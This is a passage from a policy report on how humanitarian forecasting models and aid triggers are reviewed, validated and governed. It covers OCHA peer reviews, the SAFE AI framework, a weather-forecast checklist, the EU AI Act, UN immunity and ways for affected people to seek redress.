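The report also contradicts itself. It describes the model's grid of 0.05 degrees (cells about 5.5 kilometres wide) as appropriate for a national model, but its next point calls the grid too fine for a model that depends mainly on rainfall. Anyone trying to improve the model would not know which advice to follow.

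### Typhoons and the INFORM index

In the Philippines, OCHA used a Netherlands Red Cross model that predicts the percentage of houses a typhoon will severely damage in each municipality. The Netherlands Red Cross's *Model Report* (2022) describes two storms for which the model gave late warnings. Before Typhoon Goni in 2020, the model did not predict an extreme event until a few hours before landfall. In 2019, the forecast for Typhoon Phanfone crossed the threshold only 12 hours ahead, too late to plan any aid.

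The ethical reviewer, from the London School of Economics, could not tell how much of the decision to act depended on the model. The reviewer asked OCHA to state this and to plan for cases where the model fails. The reviewers of Foresight and the Burkina Faso trigger had also asked for more thought about the consequences of a wrong forecast.

In 2023, the Centre also reviewed a model that isn't a trigger, the INFORM Risk Index, which rates countries' risk of humanitarian crises. According to *Doug Specht undertakes ethical review for UN report on INFORM Risk Index*, a news item from the University of Westminster's research institute CAMRI, Specht raised concerns about how the index treats missing data, including gaps related to international sanctions. Specht also warned that people outside the humanitarian sector could use the index to stigmatise populations.

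### How independent are the reviews?

The 2019 draft barred reviewers from assessing their own organisation's models. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Call for Reviewers* extends the bar to any other potential conflict of interest. The criticism of the Burkina Faso trigger is good evidence that reviewers can be frank about OCHA's work. But OCHA chooses the reviewers, moderates the review and issues the report, even when it built the trigger or coordinates the scheme.

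Submission is also voluntary, so an organisation that suspects its model is poor can avoid review. Reviewed models may therefore be better than average, or at least better documented.

Reviewers are unpaid and depend on what the organisation tells them. *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023), published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, describes four workshops with the Centre's team. Participants recognised that organisations might leave unflattering information off a model card. They also thought reviewers might not know whether they were expected to run the code, although under the 2019 draft technical reviewers were meant to reproduce the results where applicable. Much of this evidence is the team's own view of how reviewers and clients experience the process, but a team has little reason to exaggerate its own framework's faults.

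The 2019 draft gave the organisation the final say on publishing the results. The Centre's policy seems to have been much the same in 2023, since Partnership on AI describes moderators hoping that a client would agree to make its review public. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether the published reviews are typical. Canada's directive on automated decisions, by contrast, requires publication of at least a summary.

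OCHA's reviewers come from outside the organisation that submits the model, so they are probably more independent than the staff who validate models inside US banks. But they lack the standing to get a model changed, which US supervisors expect bank reviewers to have.

### Did anyone act on the recommendations?

Organisations do not have to make changes after a review, and Partnership on AI reports that reviewers complained in surveys that they could not see the effect of their work. The public record is also incomplete.

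The Danish Refugee Council did part of what the reviewers had requested for Foresight. It extended its tests from two countries to 26 and later added linear equations to the model. But Kjærum and Madsen compared Foresight mainly with the figures in humanitarian response plans, not with a simple linear model as the reviewers had requested.

In the Philippines, the Netherlands Red Cross contributed to the technical evaluation four months after the outside reviewer, and the ethical matrix was revised before the final report. The report still listed missing documentation and the model's unclear role in the decision as problems. In Burkina Faso, OCHA left a stop mechanism out of the new plan. The ethical reviewer noted that an evaluation in Ethiopia had already recommended one.

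OCHA may use a trigger before a review of it is published. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Triggering Anticipatory Action for Floods in Nepal* (2023) reports that a flood trigger led to payments in Nepal in October 2022 and that agencies reached more than 71,000 people. The Centre published its review of the trigger in July 2023.

OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) reports that the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads OCHA, approved a wider flood scheme in Bangladesh in January 2023. The review of that country's flood trigger also came out in July. Officials may have seen early findings in both cases, but the public could not examine them first.

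### How many models has the Centre reviewed?

The Centre has published at least 11 full reviews, as well as the partial review of Foresight. Six cover triggers for schemes that OCHA coordinates: drought in Burkina Faso, Niger and Chad; floods in Bangladesh and Nepal; and typhoons in the Philippines. The other five cover the INFORM index, a global displacement monitoring system, a population mobility model from Cooper/Smith, the Cider model from the University of California, Berkeley, and a conflict forecasting system from ACLED.

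Seven of the 11 reviews appeared between February and July 2023, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Articles Posted by Predictive Analytics Team*. The most recent appears to be the ACLED review, which the Centre for Humanitarian Data (2024) published on 26 September. In June 2026, the Centre's *Data Science* page still described the framework and explained how to submit a model, so the framework remains open, but there is little sign of recent activity.

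Some planned reviews may never have finished. The Centre for Humanitarian Data announced in *OCHA-Bucky* (2020) that it was submitting its COVID-19 model for technical and ethical review, while continuing to issue projections every two weeks. It does not appear to have published the review's results.

Eleven reviews are few compared with the 262 anticipatory action frameworks active in 2025, and none covers FEWS NET's or the IPC's hunger projections. The reviews do cover some important triggers. The Centre reports that CERF has released more than $100 million since 2020 using triggers that the Centre and other OCHA offices developed.

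### Checks that can withhold approval

The Red Cross has a stronger check. Before the IFRC funds an early action protocol, a validation committee assesses its trigger, planned activities and budget. If the committee is not satisfied, the national society must revise the protocol before receiving the money.

The funding gives national societies a reason to comply. IFRC (2024) reports that a flood protocol for Bangladesh, approved in July 2021 for five years, came with 349,920 Swiss francs. About a quarter was for stocks and yearly preparations, which the Bangladesh Red Crescent could begin before any flood forecast.

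The committee's members come mostly from within the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, which limits its independence. Five years is also a long time to rely on one approval, because farming can change, as it had in Malawi before the drought insurance failed. The Bangladesh Red Crescent reports on its protocol every year, which gives the IFRC a chance to notice such changes.

The Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent specialists in food security, nutrition and mortality, examines the evidence when IPC analysts find or project famine, or when they cannot agree. In South Sudan in 2020, after consensus broke down, the committee concluded that famine was likely in part of Pibor county, although the government disputed this. Outside review can therefore overcome political resistance to a warning as well as stop a weak one.

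In 2024, the committee rejected FEWS NET's finding that famine was possible, if not likely, in northern Gaza that April. It did not consider the evidence strong enough, and did not itself determine whether famine had occurred. The rejection prevented the finding from becoming an IPC famine classification, but FEWS NET still published its analysis.

| | OCHA peer review | Red Cross validation committee | Famine Review Committee |
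|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A model and its planned use | A trigger, with its activities and budget | A finding or projection of famine |
| When it takes place | When an organisation asks | Before the IFRC funds a protocol | When analysts find or project famine, or disagree |
| Reviewers | Unpaid outside experts chosen by OCHA | Mostly Red Cross and Red Crescent specialists | Independent specialists |
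| If the reviewers object | The organisation receives recommendations | The IFRC withholds funding | The IPC does not classify the area in Famine |
| What they cannot stop | Use of the model | Use of the trigger with other money | Publication by another organisation, or aid |

The Famine Review Committee examines one conclusion at a time rather than the method behind all the IPC's projections. It also deals only with famine, while agencies often set their triggers at lower levels of hunger. A projection of phase 4 can therefore release money for drought aid in Zimbabwe without the committee reviewing it.

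## What assurance standards have been proposed?

Few of the forecasts used to release aid have had an outside review, and agencies have no agreed standard for what a review should check. Two non-binding proposals from 2026 each supply part of such a standard. SAFE AI, a framework for humanitarian organisations, mainly covers how an agency chooses, supervises and explains an AI system. A checklist by weather researchers and economists covers how well a forecast predicts.

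### SAFE AI

The Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) was developed by CDAC Network (a charity concerned with communication in crises), the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and Humanitarian AI Advisory. The UK government funded it. The developers consulted aid agencies, researchers and technology companies, and in December 2024 held focus groups with 193 people in the Kakuma refugee camp and Kalobeyei settlement in Kenya. Version 1.1 was published in May 2026.

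In *SAFE AI*, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) present the framework as a response to problems they had described two months earlier in *The Governance Gap in Humanitarian AI*. Agencies were increasingly using AI but had no shared way to turn general principles into safeguards, and the people most affected had the fewest means of questioning a decision. The paper also singled out pooled funds, which combine money from several donors, as a high-risk gap. According to the framework, these funds currently attach no AI conditions to their grants. The UN's emergency fund, CERF, which finances many anticipatory triggers, is a pooled fund.

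SAFE AI is voluntary, and agencies that follow it receive no certificate. They assess their own systems and approve their own launches. SAFE AI's developers want an independent body to audit these assessments in a second phase, but in May 2026 they were still discussing this plan with donors and partner organisations.

The framework also covers only AI. It counts rule-based systems as a type of AI, so it could apply to a drought trigger that a computer calculates from rainfall. It would not apply to FEWS NET's or the IPC's projections, because human analysts choose the phase. So an agency could follow SAFE AI in full without ever testing the hunger projections that half of the Somali drought trigger depends on.

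### Deciding whether to use AI at all

SAFE AI divides a system's life into four stages: defining the problem, designing the system, building or buying it, and running it. Each stage includes a decision gate, where the agency chooses whether to continue. The team that builds a system should not also approve its launch, although the approving body can belong to the same agency.

The main test at the early gates is an impact assessment, for which *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) provides the questions. Before committing to AI, staff should confirm that the problem came from an existing needs assessment and was not invented to suit the technology. They should also identify who a wrong output could harm and how those people could challenge it.

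An agency should not proceed if the assessment finds certain problems that it cannot fix. For example, the system could exclude a group from aid without anyone noticing, nobody can be held responsible for it, or the main reason for using it is donor pressure. An assessment that ends in a recorded decision not to use AI counts as successful.

Systems with medium or high risk need a second, longer assessment before anyone builds or deploys them. This assessment covers several dangers of displacement forecasts, because staff must consider whether someone could intercept the outputs and use them for surveillance or coercion, and whether the system could make the agency appear to side with one party to a conflict. An agency that adopted the EUMigraTool would have had to answer the objection that governments might use the tool's forecasts against migrants. OCHA would also have had to analyse the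 potential harms of its Burkina Faso trigger before the pilot, which its ethical reviewer found it had not done.

### Technical assurance

SAFE AI proposes that agencies test a system before launch and keep testing it afterwards, which it calls technical assurance. It organises this testing around seven qualities taken from a US government framework, including reliability, safety, fairness and privacy. Staff record measures such as accuracy, precision and recall at launch, and later check whether these measures have worsened.

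SAFE AI uses "baseline" to mean a tool's performance at launch, not a simple forecast such as "no change", which repeats the last figure. Comparing a tool with its own earlier results can show that it has deteriorated, but not that it was ever better than "no change". The impact assessment does ask for evidence that AI will improve on the current approach. Foresight could meet that request by being more accurate than the figures in humanitarian response plans, without being compared with "no change".

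Each agency also chooses its own measures and pass marks. If an agency requires only 90% accuracy, a tool that never forecasts a rare emergency can pass. Its recall is zero, but if recall was also zero at launch, later monitoring will show no decline. McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that their guidance includes no minimum set of tests or performance thresholds, and leave both to the second phase.

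The framework requires a formal review of medium- and high-risk systems at least every three months. For a drought trigger, a quarterly check of recall would reveal little, because most places have only one or two rainy seasons a year. The framework also requires an immediate review when conditions change, which is more useful. One listed reason for a review is that an indirect measure no longer reflects what it stands for. This would have given Malawi's drought insurer a reason to reassess its model when farmers changed the maize they grew, if someone had told the insurer about the change.

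Outside testing is expensive. McElhinney and colleagues cite 2025 industry estimates of £100,000 to £150,000 for one thorough six-week exercise, more than the International Rescue Committee spent on all its preparations in Turkana. For medium-risk systems, they suggest a cheaper combination of the supplier's evidence, the agency's own sample tests and a review by another agency or a university. In the planned second phase, organisations in poorer countries would pay nothing for an audit.

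### Contracts, public records and incidents

SAFE AI recommends that an agency's contract for an AI system include the right to audit the system during the contract and for a set period afterwards. For medium- and high-risk systems, the agency should be able to have a third party do the audit and to share the findings. The supplier should give notice of changes to the model, accept defined liability for harmful errors, and let the agency leave and take its data with it. SAFE AI advises agencies to treat a refusal as a reason not to buy.

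These terms suit a paid product, but many forecasts are free. An agency that uses Google's flood forecasts or FEWS NET's maps has no purchase contract that could include an audit clause. The framework addresses a similar problem with models that anyone can download. An agency using one should record which version it uses, make someone responsible for monitoring it, and decide in advance what to do if it causes harm. The same precautions would make sense for free forecasts, although they would not let an agency inspect the model.

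The results of this work go into a Transparency Card. It resembles a model card, but also names the person responsible for the system and records the agency's decisions, the ways to challenge them, and any incidents. The agency should publish a summary before launch. It should also tell the people affected what the system does and how to object, in a form that field staff could share in ordinary conversation. The summary describes the system, not its individual outputs, so an agency could publish one for AHEAD without revealing that it expects violence in a particular town.

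An agency should also prepare for errors before launching a medium- or high-risk system. Staff who suspect an incident should log it at once and tell the responsible person within 24 hours, or 48 hours for a low-risk system. The agency should protect people before it investigates. An independent reviewer should join the investigation of more serious cases, and the agency should tell affected communities what happened.

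An incident includes any output that someone acted on and later found to be materially wrong, with real consequences for people. The estimate that delayed Malawi's drought payout would clearly qualify. False alarms are harder to classify because the definition does not separate a fault in the tool from an error rate that the agency accepted when it set the threshold. An agency that logged every false alarm could have an incident after most activations, even with a trigger worth using.

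### Placing three tools in the tiers

A system's risk tier determines how much of SAFE AI applies to it. The framework and the accompanying tools describe the tiers in slightly different words, and the table combines the two descriptions.

| Tier | Effect on people | Role of staff | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Baseline | Advice that is easy to reverse and does not directly influence decisions about people | Mostly internal use | None from aid recipients |
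| 2 Enhanced | Influences priorities, targeting or operations | Staff keep oversight | "May use" community data in one version, requires it in the other |
| 3 High-risk | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information, with a high cost of error | Output may be used without oversight | Requires community data |

If staff are unsure, they should choose the higher tier.

A national displacement forecast for next year's response plan fits Tier 2, because it influences decisions about programme size while planners still make them. McElhinney and colleagues also use a forecasting tool for programme staff as a Tier 2 example. The forecast resembles a Tier 1 system because it is for internal use and planners can change it, but the Transparency Card for Tier 1 excludes systems that shape decisions affecting people's access to assistance, and decisions about programme size do affect it.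 Foresight relies on national indicators rather than data collected from aid recipients, but this matters only under the stricter of the two wordings.

A score that determines which households qualify for aid belongs in Tier 3 because it directly affects access to assistance. The Tier 3 examples include an eligibility system and a system for targeting life-saving aid. However, a tool that scores people's vulnerability is listed under Tier 2, presumably because staff would only consult the score. That distinction means little if staff approve almost every score, so an agency that cannot rule this out should choose Tier 3.

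**A drought trigger that releases cash.** The trigger has features of both tiers:

| Feature of the trigger | Tier it suggests |
|---|---|
| It funds an organisation whose staff then choose the families, as in Somalia | 2 |
| It determines whether families already on a list are paid, as in Turkana | 3 |
| Staff can halt the payment | 2 |
| Nobody can halt the payment | 3 |
| A miss could leave people without food | 3 |
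| It uses rainfall data and no information about households | 1, or 2 under the looser wording |

SAFE AI does not state whether a system must have all of a tier's features or only some. The word "directly" is the hardest to apply. In Somalia, families could receive money only after the forecast crossed its thresholds, but the forecast did not determine which families received it.

The framework's examples also leave the drought trigger's tier unclear. McElhinney and colleagues describe early disaster warning as a high-risk process in which an error can be devastating, which suggests Tier 3, but their forecasting example suggests Tier 2. Under the framework's rule for uncertain cases, the trigger goes into Tier 3.

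### What the higher tier would do to an automatic trigger

The tier determines whether the trigger can remain automatic. At Tier 2, the guidance allows a system to act by itself while people watch and can intervene, which is how a stop mechanism works. At Tier 3, the system should only make a recommendation, and a human expert should make the decision. An official would then have to approve every payment, which is close to an unrestricted veto and would cause the delays that automatic triggers were meant to prevent.

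Other parts of SAFE AI give differing guidance. In one passage, McElhinney and colleagues recommend treating outputs as recommendations whenever the consequences of an error would be more than minor, which would cover a Tier 2 trigger too. Another gives anticipatory action thresholds as an example of agentic AI, meaning systems that take a series of actions without approval for each one. McElhinney and colleagues allow such systems if the agency limits what they can do alone, keeps a full log, assigns responsibility for each action and tests a way to switch them off.

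Counting approval of the trigger as the human decision could reconcile these passages. Experts and residents would examine the threshold before the season, and a narrow stop mechanism would handle faults during the season. Payments would still be automatic and fast, but SAFE AI's developers would have to state that this arrangement is acceptable.

Tier 3 would also give residents more power, including real influence over whether an agency builds the system and how it works, and the authority to make the agency pause it. For a drought trigger, residents would have a say in choosing the threshold. An agency that cannot give residents this power should not use the system.

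### A checklist for weather forecasts

*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test forecasts sent to small-scale farmers in poorer countries. AI has made weather models cheap to run, so start-ups, universities and app developers can now produce forecasts that once required a national weather centre. Governments and funders often cannot tell which forecasts are good, and if they buy the cheapest, poor forecasts may displace better ones.

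The October 2026 proposal has four principles, each with several specific checks.

One proposed standard is that developers publish enough information for an outsider to reproduce their claims. Aitken and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a buyer who saw only the percentage improvements would choose the worse of two forecasts. One group reports a 5% improvement over a forecast based on past weather, using a strong comparison and testing its model on new data. The other reports a 30% improvement, but it used a weak comparison and tested its model on the same data the model had learned from.

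Developers should also compare a forecast with the best available alternatives, including leading free models. Suppose a company's rainfall forecast is 30% better than one based on past weather, but a free model's forecast is 45% better than that same baseline. A government that bought the company's forecast would be paying for a worse forecast than it could get for free.

The comparison must cover the event that matters to the user. A model can predict total rainfall well but often forecast drizzle on dry days, which makes it useless to a farmer looking for a dry day to harvest. The comparison must also count false alarms. In another invented example, a group says it predicted the last three large floods, but it had forecast ten. Its forecasts might still be worth following, but an agency that expected every alarm to be correct would not have budgeted for the seven false alarms.

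The third principle is that developers should test a forecast on data that played no part in building it. This is hard for AI weather models because many have been trained on almost all the available weather data. If a global model was trained on data up to 2020, testing it on 2019 rainfall in a new country is not a fair test, because the training data already covered that year's weather everywhere. A separate set of rain gauges does not help, because the gauges measured the same weather. Developers can also spoil a test by trying several versions of a model on it and keeping the one with the best score.

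Because live forecasts can be worse than hindcasts, developers should disclose any differences between the tested system and the one in use, including new versions. They should also archive live forecasts before the outcome is known. A company that wants to keep its forecasts private can leave them with a trusted third party or publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file. When the company releases the forecast, anyone can recalculate the code to check that the file has not changed.

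The last principle is that a forecast must be useful for a particular decision and clear to the people who receive it. Farmers may take a 90% chance of rain to mean heavy rain and prepare for a flood that nobody forecast. Developers should therefore test the wording with users.

For humanitarian triggers, the most valuable check concerns what to test. If users receive a yes-or-no warning based on a probability threshold, developers should score that warning as delivered, along with the rules for issuing it. An agency that applied this to the Somali protocol would test the rainfall and hunger conditions together, at their actual thresholds and in every season, including those without drought.

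### What each proposal would catch

Foresight's published results would not meet the weather checklist, because they include no comparison with the "no change" rule. AHEAD's results include that comparison, and its developers have released their code and data, but they would still need to report how often large surges occurred. CERES already archives its forecasts publicly, but its developer tested it on famines and food crises that had helped shape the model.

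Using the checklist would not have revealed the main objection to the EUMigraTool, which is that a government could use a forecast of arrivals to close a border, even if the forecast is accurate, reproducible and better than every alternative. Aitken and colleagues concentrate on the quality of the forecast and do not ask whether it could expose people to violence, who is responsible for errors, or how someone can complain. SAFE AI covers all of these, but an agency could follow it and still use a tool that is no more accurate than assuming last month's figure will repeat.

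The checklist would also be harder to apply to hunger forecasts than to rain forecasts. Under it, developers must name the data they use as the truth and, where feasible, repeat the test with other data. For FEWS NET, this would mean comparing projections with household surveys as well as with its own later assessments. The results may differ, since surveys and assessments measure hunger differently.

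### Agencies' own policies

In 2022, the heads of the UN's organisations endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI, including avoiding harm, having a defined purpose and keeping humans in control. These principles apply to UNHCR's refugee models and to WFP's use of AHEAD, but they do not include a test of accuracy. They do not cover IPC phases that analysts agree on by discussion. They also do not bind the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) or the IFRC, which are outside the UN system. The ICRC published its own AI policy in 2024.

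McElhinney and colleagues argue that even when internal policies are thorough, donors and the people affected cannot compare one agency's system with another's, because each agency produces its own kind of evidence. They suggest that large agencies use SAFE AI once to check their existing rules for gaps, and then publish Transparency Cards in the common format.

Donors could make SAFE AI binding on a project, without any new law, by requiring a risk tier in the proposal, an impact assessment at the design stage, and evidence after launch that staff override the system when necessary as conditions of funding. The requirements would depend on the system's risk, not the size of the grant. Extending these conditions to pooled funds would cover many of the triggers that CERF pays for.

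### How the proposals compare

The table sets the two proposals against the eight requirements that recur in medicine, banking, public administration and weather forecasting.

| Requirement | SAFE AI | Weather checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Yes, including the reason for using AI | Yes: a particular decision by the user |
| Independent validation | Expected at Tier 3; sector-wide audit only planned | Outsiders can reproduce the results; no certifying body yet |
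| Performance by subgroup | Yes, by population group | By place, not by social group |
| Change control | Review after any significant change | Disclosure of new versions and of differences from the hindcast |
| Monitoring | At least every three or six months, depending on tier | Archived live forecasts that outsiders can score |
| Override | Yes, but unclear for automatic triggers | Not covered |
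| Records | Transparency Card and incident log | Data, code and forecasts |
| Redress | Yes, including for people who never use the system | Not covered |

Together, the two proposals cover most of what other fields require, but neither sets a minimum level of performance. If a forecast is worse than a free alternative, a developer who follows the weather checklist must disclose this, but the buyer can still choose that forecast.

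Neither proposal covers the projections that analysts make for FEWS NET and the IPC. The US bank supervisors' advice on testing expert judgment would suit these projections better.

The two proposals also do not require an agency to explain how it chose a threshold by setting out how a miss would harm families and how a false alarm would harm the agency. They do not require records of how much aid reached each district, which an evaluator needs to tell a false alarm from a crisis that aid prevented. SAFE AI would give people a way to challenge a decision, but it sets no deadline for reviewing a trigger that failed to release money, as happened in Malawi.

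## Who controls a forecast, and who answers when it does harm?

When a forecast harms someone, several organisations usually share responsibility, and few of them owe that person an explanation. In Malawi in 2016, for example, families without food could not challenge the drought insurer's model or the crop assumption behind it.

| Who | What they control | Who can call them to account |
|---|---|---|
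| Data provider, such as a statistics office | What staff count, where and how often | Its government or funder |
| Modeller | Choice of indicators, treatment of gaps, balance between misses and false alarms | Employer, and outside experts if the code is public |
| Supplier, such as Google for flood forecasts | Access, new versions, whether the service continues | Paying customers, through contracts |
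| Aid agency | The use of the forecast and the action that follows | Donors and its own board |
| Donor | Money and often the threshold | Its parliament and taxpayers |
| Host government | Access to territory, approval of official figures | Its citizens and courts |

The people who need aid appear only in the last row, and refugees usually cannot vote in the country that hosts them.

A workable division of responsibility would make the aid agency answer to affected people for the whole decision, because they can reach it most easily. The agency could then pursue whoever caused the error, if its contract allows. But this does not help when a donor shuts down a forecast or a government suppresses one, because the agency may have done nothing wrong.

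### Typhoon forecasts in the Philippines

A Red Cross typhoon scheme in the Philippines shows how forecasting changes who must answer to whom. *The Changing Face of Accountability in Humanitarianism* (van den Homberg, Gevaert and Georgiadou, 2020) examines the scheme and defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. In traditional relief work, aid staff answered mainly to their own principles and to the people they helped in person. Forecasting adds data specialists who may never meet those people.

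The specialists here belonged to 510, a data team at the Netherlands Red Cross, where van den Homberg also worked. They trained a model on 27 past typhoons to predict which municipalities would lose more than 10% of their houses. Some of their choices affected who would receive help. They preferred a model that raised too many false alarms to one that missed damage. They had no data on some kinds of vulnerability, so they used substitutes. For example, they treated the number of households living rent-free on a plot as a sign of informal settlement.

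510 was primarily accountable for these choices, but it did not make them alone. The German and Philippine Red Cross took part in critical decisions and compared the predictions with their own experience, which often led to changes. A working group of government agencies, UN bodies and charities had a smaller say. 510 was not a member and contributed through the German Red Cross, which had contracted it. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

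Accountability within the Red Cross and to donors was fairly strong. The validation committee could reject the protocol, and the German foreign ministry, which funded the scheme, required evaluations. If a typhoon did not materialise, the Philippine Red Cross did not have to return the money, so it had little financial reason to avoid false alarms.

Accountability to residents was weaker. They helped choose the early actions, and local committees helped select households, but van den Homberg and colleagues found no explicit accountability to them while the protocol was being drawn up. Accountability would also let residents demand an explanation when a plan fails. The researchers knew of only one concrete example of affected people making themselves heard, which came after Typhoon Haiyan in 2013, when evaluations found that officials had not explained clearly enough what the storm surge would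 mean for people in the city of Tacloban.

Users share responsibility for how they read a forecast. Decision-makers received maps 72 hours before one typhoon and treated them as exact, although the accompanying text explained the uncertainty. In such a case, a developer could argue that it had given a proper warning, and a user could reply that the map was misleading.

The Philippine government did not use the model, so it had no formal authority over it. Van den Homberg and colleagues report that government agencies were reluctant to act on forecasts because officials would have to answer publicly if something went wrong. The Red Cross could act earlier partly because it faced less public scrutiny.

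### What the EU AI Act covers

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern systems used for purposes on a high-risk list, Annex III. Developers of these systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed in May 2026 on a new date of 2 December 2027.

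The list includes few humanitarian forecasts, because most of its entries concern decisions about individuals:

| Humanitarian use | Is it on the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Forecasting displacement in a province or country, as AHEAD and Foresight do | No |
| Scoring households to decide who receives assistance | Yes, if a public authority, or someone acting for one, uses the score for essential public benefits |
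| Deciding where to send emergency first responders first | Yes, which could include some uses of flood forecasts |
| Assessing the risk that an individual migrant poses, or helping to decide an asylum claim | Yes, when public authorities or EU bodies use the system or have others use it for them |
| Paying when rainfall falls below a fixed threshold | No, because a simple rule written by people is not AI under the Act |
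| FEWS NET and IPC projections | No, because analysts choose the phase |

A charity that scores households for its own aid programme would probably fall outside the second entry, because it is not deciding on public benefits, but one that runs a reception centre for an Italian city might fall within it. Two families could therefore have different protection from the same score, depending on whether the charity used it for its own programme or for a city.

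The EU AI Act applies to organisations established in the EU that use AI, so a Danish charity could have duties under it even when working abroad. But the Act covers affected people only if they are in the EU, so a family in Kenya probably could not use the Act's right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system.

The European Parliament tried to add migration forecasts to the list. The amendments it adopted on 14 June 2023 included systems used by or on behalf of migration, asylum or border authorities to predict trends in migration and border crossings. The entry would have required testing and oversight but still allowed border agencies to use these forecasts. The final Act, which Parliament and member states negotiated that December, leaves the entry out.

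The amendment would have covered a border agency using the EUMigraTool's forecasts, the use critics feared most, but not a charity using the same forecasts to prepare beds on its own behalf. The Commission can still add migration forecasting to the list without a new Act, because migration is already one of the listed areas. It would have to show that the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed, and Parliament or the member states could object.

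### Immunity from lawsuits

Even if a law covers a forecast, a court may have no power over the organisation that used it. The UN Charter and a 1946 treaty, the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, protect the UN from every form of legal process unless it waives its immunity. The immunity covers OCHA, UNHCR and WFP. The AI Act has no general exemption for the UN, but immunity would normally prevent a European regulator from enforcing the Act against it.

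Without this protection, a government that objected to a famine warning could use its own courts to punish the agency that issued it. The 1946 treaty also requires the UN to provide another way of settling private disputes, such as claims for injury, but in practice the UN decides which claims qualify.

UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and almost 10,000 people died. The UN refused the victims' claims in 2013, arguing that they would require a review of political and policy matters. In 2016, a US appeals court held that the UN was immune from suit even if it had failed to provide another way to settle the claims. An agency could likewise describe its choice of a drought threshold as a policy matter. Someone harmed when a forecast missed a drought would also find it much harder to prove the cause than the cholera victims did.

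Most charities have no such immunity, but suing one would be difficult. A family would have to find a court willing to hear the case, then show that the charity owed them a duty, acted carelessly and could have prevented the loss. Suing the US government over a FEWS NET forecast would be even harder. The law that allows negligence claims against the government excludes claims for injuries abroad. It also excludes claims over discretionary decisions, and that exception protected the government after the fishermen's deaths in *Brown v. United States*.

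### Why data protection law often does not apply

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. It lets people see and correct the data an organisation holds on them, and it restricts significant decisions made by computers alone. It applies to charities based in the EU even when the people concerned live elsewhere. UN agencies follow their own data protection policies instead, which people usually cannot enforce in court.

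A forecast for a district usually contains no personal data. AHEAD, for example, works from the number of displaced people in each province, so a resident has no personal record to inspect or correct. If a model uses averages from interviews, the GDPR may protect the interview notes but not the average, as long as nobody can trace the average to an individual. A wrong average could still leave everyone in the district without aid.

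The law applies again once an agency draws up a list of households. In the Turkana cash project, a family could in principle use the law to see its registration record if an EU-based charity held the list. The drought threshold was set at a level that meant nobody received money, and the record would not show why that level was chosen.

Households that are scored have stronger legal protection. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. So an EU charity whose staff approve almost every score could not avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having a person sign each one.

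People can challenge harm to a group through human rights law. In the Netherlands, a coalition of civil society groups sued over SyRI, a system that municipalities used to identify welfare recipients who might commit fraud. In February 2020, a court in The Hague banned the system for breaching the European Convention on Human Rights. Van den Homberg and colleagues note that the court drew attention to the risk of stigmatising people in disadvantaged areas. The coalition could sue in an independent court, and the defendant had no immunity. People in a war zone who want to challenge a UN agency's forecast often have neither advantage.

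### What can an affected person do?

If a farmer's district receives no early aid because a drought trigger did not activate, the farmer may want a remedy. To obtain one, the farmer would have to learn that a forecast was involved, show that it was wrong, and find someone able to provide one.

Aid agencies already run hotlines, text-message lines and complaint boxes. In *Equipping communities for accountability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Maubert, Kemp and Haykowska found that these deal mainly with practical problems such as late deliveries. Staff who receive a complaint about a digital system often cannot change the data, because another organisation controls the database. Some staff could not explain how their own systems processed data. The findings come from 12 interviews and two workshops with aid and civil society practitioners, not from a survey of the people who make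 complaints.

Maubert and colleagues heard that people in Ukraine whose applications for international aid were rejected automatically became ineligible for national support too. They could not appeal or have their details removed from the international database. The case did not involve a forecast, but a household score shared between agencies could exclude people in the same way.

CDAC Network, which helped develop SAFE AI, supports a "right to know". In *Community-in-the-loop*, the network's director, McElhinney, describes this as a growing norm that people should learn when AI materially influences a decision about them. McElhinney also calls for explanations that people can understand and a clear way to request human review.

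| Step | Existing complaint systems | Right to know, with explanation and review |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that a tool was used | Depends on whether staff mention it | The agency discloses it |
| Contesting the result | Suited to delivery problems; staff may be unable to change the data | A person reviews the decision |
| Obtaining a remedy | Staff may correct a registration or delivery | People can seek redress, but its form is undecided |

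The right to know would help most with household scores, where an agency decides about someone it can contact. It would help the farmer less, because an agency that never planned to visit the district has nobody to notify, and the farmer may not know that aid was ever possible. Van den Homberg and colleagues describe a similar problem for people with no digital records, who cannot complain that a model has left them out because they do not know it has.

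A right limited to AI would also exclude hunger projections by human analysts. An agency could correct both weaknesses by publishing, after each season, the districts its trigger covered, the values it calculated and whether it released money. Local radio could broadcast the results. A farmers' association or village committee could then challenge the result for a whole district, which makes more sense than hundreds of individual appeals against the same rainfall figure.

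The remedy for a missed payment has to depend on why it was missed. If a faulty rain gauge prevented the payment, the agency can recalculate the index and pay late from a reserve. If the forecast gave a drought a 20% chance and the drought happened, the forecast may still have been good. Compensating everyone for such misses would turn the scheme into insurance, which needs far more money. People should still be able to ask why the agency chose that threshold for paying, and have a say in the next one.

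### The interruption of FEWS NET

The US government has paid for FEWS NET for four decades, while private contractors have run much of it. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) spent about $64 million on the contract in 2024, according to Michigan Public (2025). This funding gave one government the power to stop a service that other governments, UN agencies and charities depended on.

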